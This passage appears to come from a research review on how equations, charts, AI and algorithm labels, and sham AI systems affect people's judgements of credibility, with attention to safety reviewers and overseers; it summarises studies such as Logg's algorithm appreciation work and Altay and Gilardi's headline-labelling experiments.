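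Each participant read the abstracts of two published papers, one on food sharing among Meriam foragers in the Torres Strait and the other on how a criminal record affects black and white job seekers. Eriksson added a sentence to one abstract, chosen at random. The sentence introduced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and included an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither original abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else the symbols could stand for. Participants then rated the quality of each paper's research from 0 to 100. Since half saw the equation in one abstract and half in the other, any general preference for one of the papers largely cancels out.

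| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The advantage was statistically significant overall, for humanities and social science, and for the "other" group. The overall advantage of 4.7 points is a little over a fifth of the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two ratings. There were too few people with medical degrees to say much about them.

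Familiarity with research did not seem to help. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. Training in a mathematical subject may have helped, but Eriksson notes that people with science degrees could differ in other ways. Participants chose their own fields, so the experiment can't separate the effect of training from the effect of the interests and abilities that led people to choose it.

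The added sentence also told readers that the researchers had developed a mathematical model, which could reasonably sound like extra work. Readers who couldn't interpret the equation might have assumed that the full paper explained it. A third version that mentioned the model without the equation would have shown how much the equation itself contributed.

Eriksson's participants were still more like professional overseers than most people in these studies, because they were experienced readers judging the quality of research. An official with a social-science degree reading a report with unfamiliar mathematics is in a similar position, as is a reviewer reading a safety argument with formal notation. But officials can usually ask a colleague to check an equation, and Eriksson ran a single experiment with one nonsense sentence.

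### Trivial graphs and chemical formulas

In 2014 Aner Tal and Brian Wansink of Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab published *Blinded with science*, which claimed that trivial graphs and formulas make people believe more strongly that a product works. In one experiment, participants read about an invented trial in which a drug cut the occurrence of the common cold by "40 percent (from 87 to 47 percent)" (quoted in The New York Times' *A Persuasive Chart Showing How Persuasive Charts Are*). Some also saw a graph that added no information. According to a summary on Newswise, 96.6% of those who saw the graph believed that the drug reduced illness, compared with 67.7% of those who read only the text.

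The graph repeated the numbers, and repetition alone might have made them more convincing. In a second experiment with 56 people, Tal and Wansink therefore gave the comparison group an extra sentence repeating some of the information. KPBS (2014) reported that people who saw the graph still rated the drug as more effective. A third experiment, with 57 people, replaced the graph with a chemical formula. FoodNavigator's *Blinded by science?* (2014) reported that those who saw the formula expected the drug to work for 5.9 hours, against 3.8 hours for those who saw a description in words.

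Tal and Wansink thought graphs and formulas persuade people because they are associated with science. Lab Online's *Sometimes a graph is just a graph* reports that the graph did not seem to improve understanding or recall, and that people who both saw it and said they believed in science had the most confidence in the drug.

Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, considered whether the graph instead helped people understand how well the drug worked. The "40 percent" in the original wording was ambiguous, because a fall from 87% to 47% is a drop of 40 percentage points, or 46% of the starting figure. A graph of the two figures makes the change easy to see. The trial result also favoured the drug, so anyone who trusted the company's figures should have said that it worked, and the graph may have brought some readers closer to the correct answer.

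Dragicevic and Jansen ran four replications with 623 people on two online platforms. Text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less. The chart seemed to improve understanding, but probably only very slightly. Their study is the only replication of Tal and Wansink's paper listed in FORRT's atlas, which records it as failed. It tested charts, so the result for chemical formulas still depends on the original 57 participants.

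The original paper had not been retracted by March 2018, according to Discover's *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper Has Made Some Ironic Retractions* (2018). The title refers to retractions of other papers by Wansink, some of which contained duplicated material or unreliable data. Later that year, The Conversation counted 13 retractions and 15 corrections among his publications. Tal told Discover that he had designed, run and analysed the graph study himself, and that another researcher had reanalysed one of its datasets and found the same results. Reanalysis can rule out some calculation errors, but it can't show that the effect would appear in new participants. The failed replications are therefore a better reason to doubt the finding than Wansink's record with other papers.

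### Which effects have replicated

Independent teams have not reliably reproduced a persuasive effect for brain images, graphs or equations. In large samples of students and online workers, adding a brain scan to an article that already discusses the brain had at most a very small effect on people who saw only one version. Adding scans to expert testimony has not significantly changed mock jurors' decisions. A direct test with several hundred people did not find that charts were persuasive. The two most promising exceptions are brain images that people compare with other graphics and equations read by people without mathematical training. Each finding needs a successful replication before anyone should rely on it.

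Overseers therefore have more reason to worry about technical wording than about the pictures beside it. This is an inference, because none of these experiments tested regulators or safety reviewers, or used the kinds of figures found in reports on machine-learning systems.

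## Advice and analysis attributed to an algorithm

Crediting advice to an algorithm can make people follow it more closely or less closely, even when the advice itself stays the same. Many experiments on this question measure the weight of advice. A participant makes an estimate, sees someone else's estimate and then gives a final answer, and the experimenter calculates how far the participant moved:

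weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 40, receives advice of 60 and settles on 52 has moved 12 of the 20 points toward the advice, which is a weight of 0.6. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely.

Researchers can sometimes compare this number with a correct value, which they can rarely do with a credibility rating. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model a person who combines their own estimate with advice according to how precise each seems. In that model the weight on a single piece of advice is:

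weight = r / (1 + r)

Here r is the error variance the person expects in their own estimate divided by the error variance they expect in the advice. If the estimate and the advice are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, r is 1 and the weight on the advice should be 0.5. If the advice is an average of 314 independent estimates, each as accurate as the person's own, r is 314 and the weight should be almost 1. People usually give advice much less weight than this, moving on average only about 30 to 35% of the way towards another person's advice.

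### Identical advice with different labels

That last figure comes from earlier research reviewed in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019). The paper used the same measure to test source labels. In its first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. All then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was the average guess of 415 earlier participants and one pound below his actual weight. One group read that this was the average estimate of past participants, while the other read that an algorithm had calculated it from past participants' estimates. People who saw the algorithm label gave the advice more weight (d = 0.42), and three further experiments found the same pattern.

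| Task | Participants | Weight when credited to people | Weight when credited to an algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a man's weight | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Forecasting songs' chart positions | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Guessing a man's weight (student sample) | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Logg and colleagues called this algorithm appreciation, and it surprised specialists. They showed the materials for the attraction task to 119 researchers, mostly from a mailing list on judgment and decision-making, and asked them to predict the result. On average, the researchers expected the advice to receive 0.14 more weight when it was credited to people than when it was credited to an algorithm.

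The label clearly affected how much participants used the advice, but this doesn't show that it made the advice seem more credible than it was. Participants relied too little on the advice under both labels, and because the advice about the man's weight was nearly perfect, those who moved further towards it became more accurate. In another experiment, with 671 people, some participants were told that an algorithm had based its advice on 314 people's estimates, and others that the advice came from one randomly chosen person. By the formula above, the first group should have adopted the advice almost completely, but they gave it a weight of 0.34. The second group gave it 0.24, when 0.5 would have been about right. The same label effect would do harm if the advice were poor. However, Logg and colleagues didn't set out to compare good advice with bad, so we can't tell from their results whether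 the label affects people's ability to distinguish the two.

Participants may also have thought the two labels described different information. In the song task they read only that "an algorithm estimated" the position, and they could reasonably have assumed it used sales figures. But the effect was about as large in the first experiment, where the description made clear that the algorithm had used other people's guesses.

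Judging an argument in a report is different from estimating a number. Logg and colleagues describe an older experiment, published by Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga in 1998, that is closer to judging an argument. People working on logic problems agreed more with the same argument when they thought it came from an "expert system" (a program that applies rules taken from human experts) than when they thought it came from a person. A 1999 follow-up found that this preference persisted after people had seen the system make errors.

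The preference for algorithms weakens when people compare an algorithm with themselves. In another of Logg's experiments, 403 people chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, but when the alternative was their own, only 66% did. An overseer who has already formed a view of a case is more like the second group.

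Logg and colleagues also tested 70 US national security professionals alongside 301 online workers. Both groups estimated the man's weight and made three forecasts, such as whether Britain would begin the formal process of leaving the EU before July 2017. The online workers again gave more weight to advice credited to an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice under either label, and when the advice was credited to an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the online workers'. Expertise may not be the reason, because the two samples differed in many other ways (67 of the 70 professionals were men, for example). But Gaube's radiologists, also experts, rated advice lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI. The professionals in these two experiments seem more likely to undervalue an algorithm's advice than to overvalue it.

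### After people see an algorithm make mistakes

None of Logg's participants had seen how accurate the algorithm was. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) studied what happens when people do see this, in five experiments with 2,367 participants in total. In the first, participants played a business school admissions officer and used application data to predict how well real students had done. A statistical model made its own predictions from the same data.

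Dietvorst and colleagues divided participants into four groups. One group made 15 predictions and learned the true outcome after each, a second saw the model's 15 predictions and the outcomes, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's for ten more students would determine their pay, at $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

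The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in all five experiments, but people who had watched it perform, even those who saw it beat the human, had less confidence in it and chose it less often than people who had not watched it. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

Participants in this work who had not seen the model perform either preferred it to the human or were indifferent. Logg and colleagues point out that the work therefore doesn't show that people distrust algorithms in general, although later papers have often cited it as proof that they do. The two papers are consistent, since Logg and colleagues measured reactions before any feedback and this work measured how feedback changed them.

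People who see a model make mistakes can reasonably think less of it, especially if they expected it to be nearly perfect, but they are wrong to choose a human forecaster who makes larger mistakes. A safety reviewer who remembers one conspicuous failure by a model could similarly discount its next finding, even though the model has a better record than the available engineers. This is an inference from studies of students and online workers, who saw the mistakes one at a time. A reviewer who reads a single error rate in a report might react differently.

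### What decides between appreciation and aversion

The largest attempt to reconcile such findings is *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin* of 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people choosing between an AI and a human consider whether the AI is more capable at the task and whether the task calls for personalization, or attention to an individual's circumstances. People preferred AI only when they saw it as more capable and personalization as unnecessary (d = 0.27, 95% CI 0.17 to 0.37). In all other situations combined, they preferred humans (d = −0.50, 95% CI −0.63 to −0.37).

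The supplement to *AI aversion or appreciation?* separates these other situations. The table shows its results without eight outliers. Positive values mean a preference for AI.

| How people see the task | Average d | 80% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI more capable, personalization unnecessary | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| AI more capable, personalization needed | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| AI less capable, personalization unnecessary | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |
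| AI less capable, personalization needed | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |

Most readers would probably put predicting when a plant's control system will fail in the first row, so a machine-learning label might add some credibility to such a prediction. But the interval in that row includes slight aversion, so even there the direction is uncertain. In a check on the theory, reported in the supplement, thirteen coders rated how analytical and how emotional each of 93 decision contexts was. These ratings did not significantly predict appreciation when they replaced capability, personalization or both.

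Neither headline figure measures unwarranted credibility. People should prefer AI for tasks it does better, and the meta-analysis recorded their preferences without checking how accurate the systems really were. Many of the studies also covered subjects that have little to do with evidence, such as restaurant service, hiring and self-driving cars. The newest articles date from 2022, so nearly all of the data come from before chatbots were widely used. People's views of what AI can do have probably changed a good deal since then, which on this theory would move some tasks from one row of the table to another.

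In a more recent study, Liu and Sinchaisri ran an online game in which 69 people made forecasts about city services and received advice labelled as coming from a company's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. When participants received advice from both AI sources, they gave some weight to each and only about a third of the total weight to their own first forecast. This suggests that they were more willing to change their forecasts than Logg's participants were, although two sources of advice deserve more weight than one.

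People's response to AI advice also seems to depend on what they have to do with it. *AI aversion or appreciation?* found stronger appreciation of AI in studies of attitudes than in studies of behaviour. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarizes another meta-analysis, in which people generally preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but showed no significant preference when they only evaluated the content. The preference for human advice was also weaker in decisions with little personal relevance. Overseers have to make decisions, but usually about matters that affect other people more than themselves, so it is hard to say which finding applies to them.

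### "Algorithm", "AI" and "chatbot"

The studies in these meta-analyses described their systems in many different ways, which may account for some of the variation in their results. In the ten-term comparison discussed earlier, Langer and colleagues found that calling a system "artificial intelligence" affected people's impressions of it, but not always in its favour. Their first group of participants saw AI as more complex than an automated system, a decision support system or a computer. They also associated it with relatively high competence and were more likely to attribute human characteristics to it than to most of the others.

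The second group of participants nevertheless trusted a system less when it was called "artificial intelligence". They read a short description of a system that either evaluated call-centre workers from recordings or assigned maintenance jobs in a factory, then rated its fairness and their trust in it. "Algorithm" and "sophisticated statistical model" received higher ratings than "artificial intelligence" for both trust and fairness, and "robot" received higher ratings for trust. Langer and colleagues present these as overall differences, but they estimated them for the call-centre task, and the advantage of "sophisticated statistical model" did not appear in the factory task. A term that makes a system sound powerful can therefore make people trust it less, at least when the system judges employees.

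The terms also affected whether an earlier finding held up. In 2018, Min Kyung Lee reported that people trusted an algorithm about as much as a human manager to assign factory work. Langer and colleagues reused Lee's descriptions with six different terms. When they called the system a "computer program" or a "robot", they too found no significant difference in trust between the system and the manager. With the other four terms, people trusted the system significantly less. One of the four was "algorithm", Lee's original term, so wording can't fully explain why their results differed from Lee's. Only about 44 people read each version, so some of the variation is probably due to chance.

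Kausel, Chacón and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, tested whether the term for a system affects how much people use its advice as well as how much they prefer it. In the first of two preregistered studies, 115 people said whether they preferred human advice or one of several kinds of AI system for predicting stock prices and for judging romantic attraction. In the second, 568 people received advice labelled with one of several terms, and the researchers measured how much weight they gave it. People preferred an "algorithm" to a "chatbot" and followed its advice more closely, whether the task was objective or subjective. Readers of a report might therefore give the same analysis more weight if it is attributed to "an algorithm" than to "a chatbot".

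Langer and colleagues did not measure how much people trusted a system described as "machine learning", the label in this report's title. They asked their first group about the term, but to keep the second study manageable, they grouped the ten terms by similarity of meaning and used only six, leaving out "machine learning".

### The machine heuristic

One common explanation for algorithm appreciation is the machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are more objective than people because they follow fixed procedures and have no feelings or interests of their own. S. Shyam Sundar and Jinyoung Kim, who study how people respond to media technology, described it in 2019. The rule is partly sound, since programs don't get tired or seek personal gain, and many always give the same answer to the same input. But a model trained on biased decisions can repeat the bias just as consistently.

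Researchers test the heuristic by attributing the same information to either a machine or a person, then asking participants how objective the source is and how credible the information is. A mediation analysis then estimates how much of the label's effect on credibility is due to its effect on perceived objectivity. If people use the heuristic, the machine label should raise perceived objectivity and, as a result, credibility.

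A 2024 experiment in Germany supported only half of this prediction. It gave 1,059 adults the same information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, from either an AI chatbot or a scientist. People who saw the source as more objective did find the information more credible, but participants saw the scientist as more objective than the chatbot. On a seven-point scale, they rated the scientist's trustworthiness at 5.64 and the chatbot's at 5.11. The results may differ from Logg's because Logg compared an algorithm with other participants in a study, while this experiment compared a chatbot with a professor. The comparison with a professor is more relevant to an overseer, whose alternative is usually expert analysis.

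Mediation analysis is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the experimenters randomized the label but not how objective each person found the source. In the German data, ratings of objectivity and trustworthiness were so closely correlated that people may have been reporting one general impression twice. A more convincing test would change perceived objectivity directly, for instance by telling some participants that a system had learned from biased decisions, and then check whether the machine label's advantage disappeared.

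### Irrelevant machine-learning wording

The experiments so far changed the stated source of the advice. Machine-learning wording might also make a poor argument look better, as irrelevant neuroscience did in Weisberg's experiments. Giattino, Kwong and colleagues (2019) raised a similar concern in *The Seductive Allure of Artificial Intelligence-Powered Neurotechnology*. They were writing about companies that sell AI systems they say can read mental states from electroencephalography (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity taken from the scalp. They argued that because neuroscience and AI each seemed to have a seductive allure, a product that combined them might be "doubly-alluring".

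This was a hypothesis, and Giattino and colleagues wrote that to their knowledge nobody had studied the allure of AI-powered EEG. To support the part about AI, they cited research on overtrust, such as a 2016 study in which people deferred to a robot they had just seen perform poorly. But following a machine's instructions is automation bias, and it doesn't show that mentioning AI makes a weak argument more convincing. They also acknowledged a 2017 study in which EEG evidence affected people's judgments of the defendant in fictional criminal cases, but the overall strength of the case mattered more.

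*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) is the nearest thing to a direct test. "Trust junk" is material that increases trust in a model without helping anyone assess it. The researchers built a deliberately terrible model to predict who would pass the bar exam, which US lawyers must pass to practise. It predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time because most candidates in the data passed. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

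Correll and colleagues showed 83 online participants eight candidates each, with the model's predictions, and asked whether each candidate would pass. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and basic information about the model's origin. A second also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates. The added material was accurate but did not reveal that the model used only race and gender.

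The third group agreed with the model on 82.6% of candidates, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. Their average trust score was also higher than the first group's, at 25.3 versus 16.8. The first group rated the model's fairness across races 3.9 out of 7, while both groups with more information rated it 4.8. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and overall ethics did not differ significantly. In their written comments, 12 of the 28 people in the first group noticed a possible problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups.

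This is good evidence that technical detail can increase support for a bad model, but the experiment didn't isolate the effect of irrelevant wording. Some of the detail was misleading, because charts of grades and test scores imply that the model used them. Some was useful, because the third group saw how similar candidates had actually done, which could reasonably inform a guess about whether a candidate would pass. Every group read that an "AI system" from a prestigious university had made the predictions, so the experiment didn't test the effect of the label. It also didn't include a good model for comparison, so it can't show whether the extra detail made people worse at telling good models from bad ones or more favourable to all of them.

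More detail about a model can reduce trust in it. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested five tools that use charts to explain machine-learning models to non-experts. The better people understood a biased model, the less they trusted it. When the researchers redesigned the charts to make the models easier to understand, people noticed more bias and trusted the models less. An explanation's effect on an overseer therefore likely depends on whether it reveals the model's faults or only adds other facts.

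A limited search of the literature to December 2026 found no experiment that added irrelevant machine-learning wording to both good and bad evidence. Such an experiment could copy the two-by-two design that Väth and colleagues took from Weisberg. In a report on a chemical plant, readers could see either a good explanation of why the control system fails under heavy load (its pressure sensors respond too slowly) or a bad one (it can't cope with heavy load). Half the readers of each version would also see a sentence saying that the analysts had stored the results in a machine-learning platform. Machine-learning experts would first need to confirm that this sentence added nothing. A further version with an equally long sentence about ordinary software would show whether any effect came from length.

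The experiment would have to be large. Bennett and McLaughlin found that irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings by an average of 0.25 standard deviations. If the wording had the same effect, comparing two groups would require about 250 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting it. If the wording raised ratings of the bad report only, detecting that it had narrowed the gap between good and bad would require about 500 people for each of the four versions, or 2,000 in total. Having each person judge several reports would reduce these numbers and make it more practical to recruit working safety reviewers.

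## Text labelled as written by AI

Most of the experiments on advice attributed a calculation to an algorithm. Naming AI as the author of a text raises different questions. Suppose a report on the chemical plant states that a machine-learning model predicted the control system's failure from ten years of sensor readings. Readers learn how the prediction was made, and will probably assume that an engineer chose the model and checked its output. If the only label is "written by AI", they may wonder whether the AI made up the figures and who would be responsible for a mistake.

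Naming AI as the method could therefore raise credibility, while naming it as the author lowers it. Many people expect a machine to calculate better than a person, but they are less likely to expect it to check its sources or take responsibility for what it writes. The machine heuristic may still make text labelled as AI-written more credible when it consists mostly of figures. *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public* reports that research on automated news has mainly used topics such as weather forecasts, earthquakes and financial reports, and that some studies found readers thought AI-written texts more credible than human ones. None of the experiments described here put both kinds of label on the same report, so the contrast between method and author labels is an inference from separate lines of research.

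### The average penalty for AI-labelled news

A 2026 meta-analysis by Kim, Lee and Park combined 41 effect sizes from 31 studies that compared news labelled as written by AI with news labelled as written by a human. The AI label reduced the credibility of both the source and the message by a small but statistically significant amount.

Kim and colleagues tested three factors that might explain why the penalty varied between studies. The penalty was larger when humans had actually written the articles than when an AI had. The other two factors, how much the topic involved values and whom readers thought of as the source, showed the expected trends but were not significant.

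This last result is hard to interpret because studies that used AI-written articles may have differed from the others in topic, length or date. A better test is to randomly assign human-written and AI-written versions of the same story. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, did this and found that the penalty was about the same for both.

Their first experiment, in 2023, had nearly 2,000 American participants. Each saw 16 headlines, half of them true and half false. Journalists or other people wrote half of the headlines, and ChatGPT wrote the rest from the same news stories. Some participants saw no labels. Others saw the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" on some or all of the AI headlines, and one of these groups also saw it on some human headlines. Half the participants rated how accurate the headlines were on a six-point scale,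 and the other half rated how likely they would be to share them.

Labelling the AI headlines lowered their accuracy ratings by 0.21 points. For comparison, people who saw no labels rated true headlines 1.32 points higher than false ones. The label lowered ratings of true and false headlines by similar amounts, so it made readers slightly more sceptical without clearly changing how well they told true from false. When Altay and Gilardi averaged accuracy and sharing ratings, a label reading "false" lowered them by 9.33 percentage points, compared with 2.66 for the AI label.

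Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the human versions, so the label roughly cancelled out that advantage.

### What readers think "AI-generated" means

Altay and Gilardi's second experiment tested why the label lowers credibility. It had about 3,000 participants in the United States and Britain. One group saw AI labels with no explanation. Three other groups first read a definition of "AI-generated":

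- A journalist wrote the article, and AI improved its clarity and style.
- A journalist chose the topic and provided sources, and AI wrote a first draft.
- AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article.

The label lowered ratings by 0.10 points when participants read no definition and by 0.08 when they read that AI had done everything. It had no significant effect with either of the other definitions. Altay and Gilardi concluded that readers who see an unexplained label assume full automation.

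"Full" may be slightly too strong, because people who had read no definition of the label tended to agree that AI had written the whole article (5.11 on a seven-point scale) but to disagree that it had chosen the topic (3.29). The experiment still suggests that a reader who sees only "AI-generated" on a safety report may mark it down because they wrongly assume it lacked human involvement. A sentence explaining what the AI did could prevent this.

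A shorter explanation might also work. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* describes an experiment by Patrick Merle, Mitch Krueger and Erika Schneider in which people found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than those labelled "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced". But in another experiment, described below, changing "generated" to "edited" made no significant difference. Listing sources may help more. Altay and Gilardi cite an American study in which readers trusted AI-labelled articles less, but much of this effect disappeared when the articles listed the sources the AI had used.

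### An experiment in which the label helped false posts

In a Chinese experiment published in 2026, an AI label made true science posts seem less credible and false ones more credible. This is more worrying than a small, equal drop in credibility for all posts.

The researchers took health claims from an official Chinese website that debunks rumours and used GPT-4 to turn them into eight posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. Four posts were accurate and four repeated the rumours, on subjects such as cancer risks from food and the prevention of eye disease. Between March and May 2024, 433 people rated how reliable each post was, from 1 to 5. For each post, the survey software randomly showed or omitted a red line at the top that read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI". The participants knew that some posts were correct and others incorrect.

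The table gives the average ratings relative to true posts with the label, calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model.

| | Without AI label | With AI label |
|---|---|---|
| True posts | +0.21 | 0 |
| False posts | −0.63 | +0.09 |
| Gap between true and false | 0.84 | −0.09 |

Without the label, people rated true posts well above false ones. With it, they no longer distinguished between the two on average. They rated false posts slightly higher, but the difference was not significant.

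Most of the change came from the false posts, and the effect varied by topic. For a person with average attitudes to AI, the label raised the rating of false posts about food by 1.05 points. Given the overall average, the rise for false posts about disease must have been closer to 0.4.

### What might explain the crossover

The researchers suggest that the label first makes a post seem objective, which makes false claims that look factual more credible. Readers who then think harder about the quality of the explanation may remember that AI seems cold and mechanical, which makes the true posts less credible. But the experiment did not measure either reaction, and the true posts also made factual claims, so seeming objective should have made them more credible too.

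Attitudes to AI don't explain the crossover either. When posts were labelled, people with more negative attitudes lowered their ratings of true posts more and, on the food topic, raised their ratings of false posts less. Negative attitudes therefore reduced ratings of both kinds of post, whereas the label itself reduced ratings of true posts and increased ratings of false ones.

A simpler possibility is that the red warning distracted people from the content. Readers who pay less attention to a post's claims should rate true and false posts more similarly, which would fit the nearly equal ratings of labelled posts. The researchers had also chosen false posts that scored between 1.5 and 2.5 in a pretest and true posts that scored above 3.5, which left the false ones more room to rise than to fall. Recording how long people spent on each post, or showing an equally prominent red line about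 something irrelevant, would help test whether the warning distracted them.

### Other tests of the crossover

A limited search to December 2026 found no direct replication. The closest comparison is *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy* (2024). Li and Yang recruited 800 people from the same Chinese survey platform in April 2024. Each person read four health-related texts: an accurate and an inaccurate news item, and an accurate and an inaccurate advertisement. Half saw "Content generated by AI" beside every text, and the others saw no labels.

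Li and Yang found no crossover in belief. On a seven-point scale, participants rated accurate texts 1.13 points more accurate than inaccurate ones with the AI label and 1.16 points more accurate without it. Willingness to share the texts did show a crossover. With the label, it fell by 0.18 points for accurate texts and rose by 0.10 for inaccurate ones. This interaction was statistically significant but very small.

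The contrast with the Weibo experiment is striking because the two studies had the same dates, survey platform and broad subject. But Li and Yang's participants saw labels on everything or nothing, and the labels were in a corner rather than in red at the top. Their two groups also may not have been fully comparable, because Li and Yang recruited everyone for the labelled group before starting on the unlabelled one. Even so, an effect as large as the one in the Weibo experiment should have been easy to see among 800 people.

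Research on images also gives little support for the idea that AI labels make false claims more credible. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans misleading posts with AI-generated images. In the first of their two experiments, an "AI-Generated" label lowered belief in the posts' claims by 0.14 standard deviations. All the posts were misleading, so the experiments didn't test the label's effect on true ones.

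Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge posts that combined a true or false claim with a human-made or AI-generated image. People treated an AI label on the image as a sign that the claim was false. They correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims with AI images when the images were labelled and 82.1% when they weren't, but labels also made them reject more true claims with AI images. People in the groups that saw labels also believed more of the false claims with human-made images, perhaps because the missing label reassured them.

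Overall, discrimination was slightly worse with labels (d′ = 0.41) than without them (0.47), though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.046). Like the Weibo researchers, Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels can reduce discrimination, but they found the opposite effect on labelled false posts. Until someone repeats the Weibo experiment with more posts, its result is better treated as a warning about what a label might do than as an established effect.

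### Disclosure before and after reading

Overseers may learn that AI wrote a document only after reading it. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues compared early and late disclosure in an experiment with 1,500 American adults in December 2024. Everyone saw four real social media messages from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, about subjects such as melanoma and safe antibiotic use. As far as the researchers knew, AI had not produced any of them.

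Some participants saw a badge and caption stating that AI had generated or edited each message. Others saw a statement that the CDC had not used AI, and others saw no mention of AI. A final group read all four messages without a label and then learned that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI for messages like these and had decided not to disclose it.

Early disclosure lowered the messages' credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Messages labelled "edited" were no more credible than those labelled "generated". Explicitly denying the use of AI did not raise credibility significantly above saying nothing, which suggests that most people had not suspected AI.

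Late disclosure damaged the CDC's reputation more than early disclosure did. Early disclosure lowered the CDC's trustworthiness by 0.18 points and late disclosure lowered it by a further 0.50, although Long and colleagues write that early disclosure preserves an institution's credibility. However, people in the late group learned about a cover-up as well as about AI, and they might have reacted just as badly to news that the CDC had secretly hired an advertising agency. The experiment also can't show whether late disclosure changes belief in the messages, because participants had already rated them by then. We therefore can't infer from it whether an overseer who has accepted a report's conclusions would reconsider them after learning that AI wrote it.

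Early disclosure also seemed to reduce learning. Long and colleagues report that people who saw it retained 17% less information, but the coefficient they give corresponds to 17% lower odds of answering a question correctly. Participants overall answered about 79% of the questions correctly. From that level, 17% lower odds would mean a fall to about 76%, a much smaller loss than the one reported.

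### Does AI branding always inflate credibility?

Readers on average find news slightly less credible when it carries an AI label, so AI branding does not always make information more credible. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a similar effect in Britain, while *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found no significant effect on policy arguments. Belief clearly increased only for the false posts in the Weibo experiment. Warning overseers that they will be too impressed by anything labelled "AI" could therefore worsen their judgement if they already mark AI-written work down.

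AI writing may itself add more unwarranted credibility than the label does. Altay and Gilardi's participants preferred ChatGPT's headlines when they didn't know who had written them. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes research where AI-written texts debunking false claims were more persuasive than human ones, while an "AI-written" label made both kinds seem less persuasive. An overseer who reads a fluent, unlabelled report benefits from any added clarity, but might also mistake good prose for good analysis.

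Nearly all of this evidence comes from members of the public reading headlines or social media posts. Altay and Gilardi describe an older Dutch experiment that included professionals. Journalists preferred computer-generated news articles when they were labelled as written by a human, while other readers tended to prefer them when they were labelled as written by a computer. The journalists had a stake in the comparison because the computer was doing their job. A safety reviewer reading an AI-written safety report may or may not react the same way.

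## Sham systems presented as AI

It is often unclear how much belief a labelled report deserves. Sham systems avoid this problem. A researcher tells people that an AI is helping them or reading their thoughts, when no such system exists. Any belief in its output must therefore come from how the researcher presented it and what people already expected.

Testing with a sham comes from medicine, where researchers give some patients an inactive pill to measure how much of a drug's benefit comes from expectation. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two uses of the method. Comparing a sham with no treatment measures the placebo effect, while comparing a real system with a sham shows what the real system adds. Most of the experiments below make the first comparison.

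### Expecting help from an AI that does not exist

Kosch and colleagues asked people to rearrange jumbled letters into English words. They told participants that an AI would monitor their heart rate and facial expressions through a webcam and choose puzzles of suitable difficulty. In fact, the puzzles came in random order. In the more tightly controlled of the two experiments, 75 people attempted 40 puzzles with the supposed AI and 40 without it.

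Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, gave 64 people a faster task. A letter flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second, and participants pressed a key to say which of two letters it was. Electrodes on their fingers supposedly let an AI adjust the pace to their stress.

*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) is the most recent of these studies. "AI washing" means exaggerating what AI contributes to a product. The researchers had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary office mouse, and told them that machine learning was smoothing the cursor's movements in one round but not in another.

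| Task | Expected with sham AI | Expected without | Actual with sham AI | Actual without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles | 24.4 of 40 solved | 21.1 | 24.5 | 24.3 |
| Letters | 142 of 200 correct | 130 | 180 | 179 |
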